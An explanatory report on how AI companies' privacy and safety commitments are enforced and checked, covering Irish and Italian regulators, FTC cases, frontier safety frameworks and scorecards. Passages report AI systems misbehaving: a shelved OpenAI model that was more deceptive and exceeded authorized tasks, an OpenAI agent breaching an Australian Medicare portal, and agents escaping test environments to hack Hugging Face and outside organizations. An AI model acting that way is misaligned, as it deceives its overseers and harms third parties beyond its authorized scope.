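Other lawyers doubt it. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish office, which the DPC hadn't recognized when the conduct took place. If Ireland therefore can't punish that conduct, no regulator can, because Italy no longer has the power to. The article's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no European office. If DeepSeek opened one and had it recognized a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would end every pending case.

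The judgment seems weak on this point because the court assumed that Ireland could take over without explaining where Ireland would get the power to punish conduct that had already ended. According to the article, the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer that question. The concern would mostly disappear if the DPC brought a case about ChatGPT's launch and the courts upheld it. The Garante doesn't seem to have announced an appeal.

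In March, a commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum found no other final decision by a European regulator about ChatGPT's launch, although regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023.

### How Ireland supervises AI companies

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for a large part of the industry. It does much of its AI work through what it calls supervision, which its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company tells the DPC about a product before launching it in Europe and hands over documents such as risk assessments. The DPC then raises concerns and usually makes recommendations, which the company can act on while the product is still easy to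 change.

The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025. The companies involved included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X and DeepSeek (Data Protection Commission, 2026). AI accounted for one in four of the DPC's engagements with companies in 2025, up from one in 35 in 2021, according to Gazette.ie's *GDPR remains 'fundamental' to AI regulation* (2026).

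The DPC says its supervision brought "significant improvements" in companies' legal basis for using data, their explanations to users, the amount of data they collect and their protection of children. This is the DPC's assessment of its own work, and its summary doesn't link any improvement to a particular company, so readers can't use it to compare OpenAI with Google.

The most common problem seems to have been poor explanation. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that about 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency. Some companies believed they had a good reason to say little, for instance because fraudsters who learn how a fraud detector works may find a way around it. The DPC replied that companies must inform people before using their data, and that explaining afterward does not make up for failing to do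 so. It also criticized notices that are hard to find or placed in features people don't use.

The 72% doesn't measure how often AI companies break the law. Supervision often happens before launch, so many of the decisions probably concerned draft notices that no user had seen.

### Plans to train on private messages

On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that it had stopped several companies' plans to train models on data from private messages handled by their AI agents or similar tools. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can now connect to email and messaging accounts. After talks with the DPC, the companies gave "clear commitments" not to train on this data, according to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The DPC didn't name them.

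People who had never used the agent had the most to lose. If the bakery worker emailed a friend about the rash, and the friend used an agent to sort incoming mail, the email would reach the AI company through the friend's account, even if the worker had turned off training in their own ChatGPT account. The worker would never have accepted the company's terms and probably wouldn't know the agent existed. The GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, but the worker wouldn't know which company to write to. The friend can agree to share their own messages, but can hardly consent for everyone who has written to them.

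The DPC called training on private communications "a serious intrusion" and said it doesn't comply with the GDPR. The DPC was describing plans that the companies had dropped, so this is its legal view and not a finding against a company.

The promises are also limited, because the statement deals with training. An agent can presumably still read the worker's email to sort it, and the company may keep a copy for other purposes. The email contains health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most data. The DPC obtained separate promises on such sensitive data from several companies, but says those talks are still going on.

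A good deal remains unknown:

- **The companies.** The DPC's September list of firms it supervises includes several that make agents, but guessing from that list would be unfair to any that never had such a plan.
- **The region.** Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the promise as covering Europe. The DPC's statement doesn't specify, and its powers wouldn't protect someone in Texas.
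- **The material.** An agent might write a summary of someone's inbox, and the DPC doesn't explain whether a company could train on that. Users can also paste a friend's email into an ordinary chat.
- **The duration.** The DPC doesn't give an end date or explain whether a company must warn it before changing its mind.
- **The checks.** The DPC says it will work to ensure that companies keep their word, but not whether it will inspect their training data.

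For now, outsiders can't verify these promises and don't have their wording. The first thing to look for is a matching statement in the companies' own privacy policies, because people can hold a company to a statement it publishes.

### X's agreement to stop using European posts

The DPC's 2024 case about Grok is much better documented publicly. X had been using its European users' public posts to train Grok. That August, the DPC applied to the Irish High Court under a law that lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data. According to Kelly and O'Shea, the DPC described this as the first such action by any lead authority.

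X agreed to suspend its use of EU users' posts that it had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024, to train its AI tool, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). X later made the suspension permanent, and the case ended in September on that basis.

This agreement names the company, the users, the kind of data, the dates and the purpose. If a leak showed that X had trained a later model on a European user's post from June 2024, X would clearly have broken its commitment. But the agreement left open whether the training had been legal, and suspending the use of posts doesn't remove them from a model already trained on them. The agreement also didn't settle the wider question of X's training, and the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the DPC announced a formal inquiry in the second quarter of 2025 into X's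 use of Europeans' data to train generative AI.

### Deception cases in the United States

American federal law has no one-stop-shop and no general requirement that companies have a legal basis for processing personal data. The FTC mostly has to show that a company deceived people. Its cases are unusually relevant to commitments because they start with what the company said.

To break the deception rule, a claim or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable person and must be "material", meaning that it could affect people's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

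The FTC's 2026 case against OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas alleged that OkCupid broke its own privacy policy. The policy said OkCupid would share users' personal information only as the policy described, or after telling users and letting them opt out. According to the FTC's complaint, in September 2014 OkCupid gave an unrelated AI company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information, although the policy didn't list that kind of company and users had no chance to opt out. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* adds that OkCupid allegedly set no limits on what the recipient could do with the photos, and later tried to conceal the sharing.

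If the allegations are true, this is a clear breach of a commitment. The promise would matter to someone deciding whether to upload a photo to a dating site.

The companies settled by agreeing to an order that forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal data or what their privacy controls do. The order lasts twenty years and requires them to keep compliance records for ten. The terms that ArentFox Schiff lists include no payment and no requirement to delete the photos or any model built from them. That seems a mild result for a case involving three million photos, twelve years later. But once a judge approves the order, a company that violates it can be held in contempt of court. The order was still awaiting approval when ArentFox Schiff wrote.

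A settlement also means that no judge decides whether the accusations are true, so people who cite the case should write that the FTC "alleged" the sharing.

ArentFox Schiff advises companies to avoid phrases like "we never" and "we always" unless they are sure the claim is true and will stay true until the next policy update. This is sensible legal advice, but it is easier for companies to make vaguer promises than to keep specific ones, and doing so would leave users with fewer promises to check.

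#### The FTC and the largest AI developers

The FTC's record on frontier labs and user data is thin. In a speech on March 12, 2026, the head of its consumer-protection bureau described several AI cases, but none accused a frontier lab of misusing conversations. In Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, the examples are much smaller companies:

| Company | What the FTC did |
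|---|---|
| Workado | Alleged that it advertised an AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate, when internal tests on non-academic writing found 53.2% |
| Air AI | Sued it over promises about what its software would earn for customers |
| Cleo AI | Obtained $17 million from this cash-advance company over claims to consumers |
| Rytr | Canceled a 2024 order against this AI writing service, over fake reviews that others might create with it |

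The FTC's 2024 case against Rytr rested mainly on what other people might do with the tool, so the Rytr decision doesn't mean the agency has given up on AI enforcement. A company that misdescribes its own use of chats would be in a different position, and Mufarrige called action against deception "critical" to people's adoption of new technology.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered larger companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information for a study of how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The orders are compulsory but don't accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The speech also didn't mention a response to the groups that had asked the FTC to stop Meta from using chats to target ads. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so there may be one that hasn't been made public.

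Mufarrige argued that privacy, unlike price, is often a "secondary characteristic", so claims about it may be less likely to be material. This could make future privacy cases harder. An AI company could argue, for example, that people choose a chatbot for the quality of its answers and barely think about its data policy.

That defense might work for a vague sentence deep in a policy. It would be much weaker if a company trained on the chats of people who had opted out, because those users looked for the setting and changed it, which is good evidence that the promise affected their conduct. Mufarrige also accepted that privacy is a core feature of some products, and a company that advertises its chatbot as private would struggle to argue that its customers don't care about privacy.

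#### The states' subpoena to OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer-protection laws without waiting for the FTC. In June 2026, several subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it takes the states' concerns seriously and would respond "constructively", and it pointed to its protections for children, such as age prediction and parental controls.

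OpenAI's reply confirms that the subpoena exists, but very little else is public. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no answers when it published the story on June 13. Condon mentions that OpenAI had faced scrutiny over its use of health data and other personal information, but doesn't report that the subpoena covers either. It would be wrong to call this a privacy investigation unless the subpoena itself or an attorney general confirms that it is one.

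Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed earlier that month, goes further because OpenAI must answer the state's accusations in court. It followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI says it cooperated with law enforcement in both cases.

The subpoena arrived days after OpenAI filed papers to sell shares to the public. Companies selling shares generally have to tell investors about serious legal risks, so OpenAI may disclose more about the investigation in its filings than the attorneys general do.

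### Negotiated supervision or public penalties

The main argument for negotiating with companies is that it can prevent harm. Once a company has trained a model on private messages, nobody can cleanly remove them, and a fine three years later wouldn't help the people who wrote them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) says it prevented that training.

Negotiation can also improve a product that goes ahead. Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. Meta resumed it in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's answers. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator, who otherwise criticizes European enforcement,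 counts this as a success.

The Italian case makes penalties look weak by comparison. The annulment came almost exactly three years after the fault, and OpenAI paid no fine. Ireland has also been slow to collect its fines. By September 2025 it had collected only 0.6% of those it imposed on big technology companies, according to a figure from the privacy group noyb quoted by PPC Land. Noyb is a fierce critic of the DPC, and billions in fines were still under appeal, so the figure shows delay more than failure. Companies' lawyers can still take that delay into account.

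The main argument against relying on negotiation is its secrecy. Several companies planned to do something that the DPC considers illegal and seriously intrusive. Users don't know which companies these were, so they can't take this into account when deciding whose agent to connect to their email. The companies dropped their plans and, as far as anyone knows, faced no penalty. If that is the usual outcome, a company may as well propose the aggressive version first and see whether the regulator objects.

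Private agreements also don't settle what the law is. A smaller company that wants to train on messages can read the DPC's statement, but it has no reasoned decision to study or challenge. A published penalty would give it one, if the courts upheld it.

Regulators need a credible threat of enforcement when they negotiate with companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of data to China. But it issued reprimands in the other decisions in its 2025 report where it found an infringement, according to William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year*. It reached an agreement with X only after going to court.

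Italy's temporary ban may be the best argument for strong early action. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. That was more than the fine achieved in the following three years, and the changes did not have to wait for an appeal.

Negotiation seems the better way to stop a harmful plan quickly, but the resulting promises should be public. The DPC has a decent reason to protect companies that describe their plans early, since they might stop doing so if every bad idea became public. It could protect them and still require every company whose agent reads email to publish the same sentence, "We do not train on your private messages or on those of people who write to you." Readers wouldn't learn which companies had planned otherwise, but they could hold each company to its promise, and the regulator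 would have a much simpler case against any company that broke it.

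## Comparing model releases with safety frameworks

Privacy investigations take years, but anyone can compare a model release with a company's safety promises in an afternoon, because the company publishes both the promises and much of the evidence. The work has five steps:

1. Find the first day on which the public could use the model.
2. Find the version of the safety framework in force that day, and any pledges to governments that still applied.
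3. List what the company had to do before release, copying verbs like "will", "intend to" and "may" exactly.
4. Compare the list with the system card. Check the card's date and whether it gives a result for each test.
5. Ask the company about anything missing, and record its answer or its silence.

For the third step, METR's comparison of frameworks is a good guide to what to look for, such as conditions for halting development and a promise not to underestimate a model's abilities during tests.

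A company that publishes a model card late may still have tested the model on time. In the 2024 Seoul pledge, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to "publicly report" its capabilities and limitations, but they set a deadline only for the assessment.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

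Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about its safety tests. The dates below come from TIME, Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Let anyone use the "experimental" model for free | None |
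| April 3 | Told a reporter there was no card because the release was experimental | 9 days |
| April 16 | Published a short card with a brief section on safety | 22 days |
| April 28 | Published a 17-page version with specific test results, mentioning unnamed outside testers | 34 days |
| Late June | Published a longer report | About 3 months |
| Late August | Named some of the outside testers to TIME | About 5 months |

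Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, defended the missing model card in April. She said the company had already run safety tests, and that experimental releases let it collect feedback in a limited way before the full launch, when it would publish a card. Google had just offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Her defense would be a good one for a trial with a few thousand people, but not for a release of that size. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could start that week, even though Google called the release experimental. It is therefore sensible to count the day the public got access as the release date when checking Google's commitments.

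In the 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. Critics said Google had violated both this pledge and the one it made in Seoul (Fortune, 2025). A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Neither pledge sets a publication deadline, and the report did eventually appear, so Google has a case on the wording alone. That case is weak, though, because the public needs the report most when the model is new.

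In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust". Their best point concerned outside testers. In Seoul, companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. Google avoided direct questions about this in April and left the testers' names out of its reports. It then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. PauseAI calls the silence an explicit violation. That seems fair for the months when Google wouldn't answer, though the pledge has no deadline.

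The lawmakers' complaint about when the British institute got access was weaker. Google shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, but under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The commitments also mention companies' home governments, and Google's is the US government.

Like Google, OpenAI has published a safety report late and decided that a model didn't need one. Its report on Deep Research came 22 days after the tool's release. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", even though it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a report. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller report once per "model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that this could leave out specialized versions, which can behave quite differently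 from the original. Anyone checking these commitments should record the exemptions as part of the promise, because a company that decides which models count can avoid publishing a report without breaking its word.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on Wednesday, July 9, 2025, at an event covered in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. It published no system card. xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed, reported Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, wrote on X that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless".

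The framework in force was a draft dated February 20, 2025. In it, xAI (2025) planned to share benchmark results "with relevant audiences" after major releases. This is much weaker than the promise to publish that people often describe, because the sentence comes under a heading about things that xAI "may publish", and a government agency could be a relevant audience. The draft also applied only to models "not currently in development". Outsiders don't know whether xAI was already working on Grok 4 in February, so they can't tell whether the draft covered it.

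xAI did clearly miss its own deadline. It had planned to release an updated framework within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, put the deadline at May 10, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The update arrived on August 20, six months after the date on the draft. The draft also fell short of what xAI had promised in Seoul. Companies had agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but xAI's draft had "X%" where the thresholds should have been, with a suggested number beside each.

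#### What the card contained

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on the same day as the final framework, 42 days after the release. Putting its results next to the draft's suggested limits is revealing. Grok 4 should score below the limit on each test.

| Test | Suggested limit in February | Grok 4's result in August |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions (VCT) | 15% | 60% to 71% |
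| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% to 88% |
| Finding mistakes in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 44% to 47% |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 43% |

In the final framework, xAI (2025) kept the limit on lying, the only one of the six that Grok 4 had met. It dropped the other five and added a rule that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

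This was probably less serious than it looks. The February numbers were only examples, and xAI never made clear whether they applied to a model with its safeguards switched on. The company removed safeguards before running the biology and hacking tests in August. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests also makes sense, since a model that knows a lot of virology isn't dangerous if nobody can extract that knowledge. But xAI published the new limits and the results together, six weeks after the release, so nobody could have used the limits to predict whether the company would hold the model back.

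The card also doesn't clearly show that Grok 4 met the new rule. xAI reports that the model answered 0% to 1% of the harmful questions in xAI's own collection, but these covered crime in general and seem to be separate from the restricted biology and chemistry questions. On a public test of harmful tasks for AI agents, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time.

A critic's informal check gave another reason for doubt. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that, about a week after xAI published the card, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The model later stopped complying. One prompt can't show how often the model complies with such requests, but xAI's filters should have caught a request of this kind.

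AI Lab Watch also noticed that xAI had edited the card. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester and included its finding that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other companies' models. On August 21 or 22, xAI removed the institute's name and this finding without announcing the change, and left the card's date as August 20. There may be an innocent reason, such as a confidentiality agreement, but xAI kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found the model weaker than human professionals at hacking.

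xAI's later record is better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated November 17 and describes safety testing before deployment. On December 31, xAI (2025) replaced its framework, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests under the new one, including a section on harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a public change log, which records that the company corrected several results five days after the card's original date, including the one for lying. Correcting results isn't ideal either, but readers can see that it happened. In its newest framework, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It only "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, so a checker can't assume that every new Grok will get a full assessment.

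### Models that only staff can use

Comparing release dates with card dates doesn't show what a company does with a model before releasing it. Employees may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments, and if it can hack other systems, it can do so from inside the company during that time.

Frameworks vary in how well they cover internal use of models. In its February draft, xAI intended to have safeguards against loss of control before "broad internal or external deployment". AI Lab Watch points out that the final version doesn't explain whether "deployment" includes internal use. Anthropic promises to cover an internal model in its regular Risk Reports if the model could pose significant extra risks, and to publish a discussion within 30 days of deciding that a model meets that condition. This is more specific, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the decision,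 and outsiders don't know which models it is using. Outsiders mostly can't verify companies' promises about internal use until something goes wrong or a regulator asks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety framework required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that promise on February 24, 2026.

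| Version | When Anthropic would hold back |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for training or deploying a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety |

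The policy currently defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Outside the two situations in the last row, Anthropic recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Neither situation covers the race most people worry about, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

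Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests had become too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

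The argument about competitors is reasonable, but if every lab uses it, none of them will stop. Anthropic's review of its old policy also counts against the change. The company wrote that requiring safeguards before a launch had pushed it to build better ones faster. The new version replaces much of that pressure with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on.

It is more accurate to call this commitment revised than broken, although Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider it broken. Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect, explained it at length, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". To show that Anthropic broke the old promise, a critic would need evidence that it trained or deployed a model before February 24 without the safeguards the policy required. But a promise to pause is valuable only because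 it holds when pausing is hard. If a company drops the promise as that moment gets closer, people have good reason to discount its next one, even if the company followed its rules for changing the text.

Anthropic has revised the policy at convenient times before. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. To its credit, the company disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These were small breaches of its commitments. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

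Other companies have loosened their frameworks too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a model's ability to persuade people from the categories it tests before release. Kahn and Nolan reported that it would also consider releasing a critically risky model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic published a justification for its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had weakened without a clear one.

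#### The critics' statement

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI development to go faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

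The number of signatures shows how much trust Anthropic has lost, but it doesn't add evidence about what the company did. Hendrycks, a director of the center, was advising xAI in 2025. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, and the February change is public. But xAI had the worse record by most of the measures in this section, so readers shouldn't take the statement as a ranking.

### Models that companies held back

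Companies sometimes give up time or money for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

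This is decent evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the safety framework stopped this one, because OpenAI would also have commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. Outsiders could tell which reason applied only if OpenAI published the standard, the model's score and the rule it used to judge the score against the standard. Outsiders also rarely hear about models that companies quietly shelve, so the public record probably makes companies look less cautious than they are.

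On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

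Nothing in the February policy obviously required this pause, so Anthropic did more than it had promised. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. The benefit may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic announced the pause 12 days after the critics' statement and shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. Those are reasons to watch whether it keeps to the January date, though outsiders may have trouble telling when a training run begins.

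### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

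How badly OpenAI behaved depends on when its staff learned what the agent had done. If they knew in June, three months of silence is hard to defend. If they found out in September while searching old records, the delay is mainly a failure of monitoring. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Those dates are consistent with OpenAI finding the cases in a later search, but they don't prove that it did.

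The harm also depends on which records the agent could reach. A Medicare portal might hold billing statistics or individual patients' claims, and only the claims would expose anyone's medical history. The prime minister's description suggests limited harm but doesn't list the records.

OpenAI's main public commitments didn't clearly require it to tell Australia. In Seoul, companies promised to share sensitive safety information with trusted parties such as their home governments, which in OpenAI's case is the US government. The effects the prime minister described were also far below the level of severe harm in either of OpenAI's safety frameworks.

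The laws fit this case almost as badly. Australia's privacy law generally requires an organization that holds personal information to report a serious breach of it, but the portal's operator couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mainly as deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, and the report would have gone to the state rather than to the Australian government. Unless OpenAI had promised somewhere to notify organizations that its agents break into, no commitment covered the late warning. A one-sentence promise to tell any affected organization within, say, three days of discovery would fix that.

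### When a framework becomes a legal duty

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, the day after xAI replaced its framework. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Repeating xAI's 42-day delay today would therefore probably break the law, whereas in 2025 the delay only went against industry custom. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

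Anyone comparing a release with a safety framework first has to work out which document the law applies to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company addresses legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. A company could therefore depart from its voluntary framework without breaking the law, as long as it followed the legal one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the companies had good reasons to keep their more ambitious promises in voluntary documents, where breaking them would not lead to fines.

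SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for large AI companies, and the vague wording of many frameworks would make violations hard to prove. The law does cover frameworks for models that a company uses only internally, while voluntary promises are often vague about such models.

#### The European inquiries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their voluntary commitments. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

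The first test concerns two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies.

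On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. The Commission has made no finding so far.

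The companies' strongest defense may be that the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has the better argument on the purpose of the law, since the organizations that the agents hacked weren't taking part in the research, but it is less certain that the text supports that argument. If the exemption does cover these tests, the AI Act could require a company to assess a model carefully before selling it in Europe, yet impose few obligations when the same model breaks into a European company's systems a month earlier.

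## Scoring companies on their commitments

Comparing one model release with one framework shows whether a company kept a particular promise. To compare whole companies, researchers build scorecards, which apply the same questions to every company and add up the answers. Scorecards are easy to read and quote, but researchers have to make several choices that can change a score substantially, and most readers see only the final number.

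### How to build a scorecard

The work has six steps:

1. Choose the commitments, preferably ones that every company on the list has made.
2. Split each commitment into indicators, which are single questions that evidence can answer.
3. Decide what counts as evidence, how to score a company that has published none, and when to stop collecting.
4. Have two people score every indicator separately and note a source for each answer.
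5. Work out how often the two agreed, then settle the disagreements.
6. Send each company its draft scores and invite corrections before publishing.

Shared pledges to a government are the easiest to score because every company agreed to the same words. Privacy policies are much harder to score because each company promised something different. A company that never promised to keep chats out of training can't break that promise, so counting only broken promises would overrate the company.

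Inviting corrections catches mistakes and can bring out new facts. AI developers that submitted reports for a Stanford transparency index in 2024 disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of its 100 indicators. But companies may correct only the entries that hurt them. Scorers can limit this by asking for a public source for every change and printing the original score next to the corrected one.

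### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. Apple joined last, in July 2024. The researchers scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores, using only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. They searched for documents on each indicator by hand and with an AI search tool.

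The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The scores date from when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are too old to describe either company today. xAI hadn't joined the pledge and has no score.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have testers attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
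| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Each indicator counts equally, so a commitment with more indicators counts for more. Public reporting is worth seven of the 30 points, while encouraging outsiders to report flaws is worth two. Public reporting has more points because the White House wrote more clauses about it, not because anyone judged it three and a half times as important. If each commitment counted equally, the average score would fall to 49% and OpenAI's would rise to 85%.

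#### Protecting model weights

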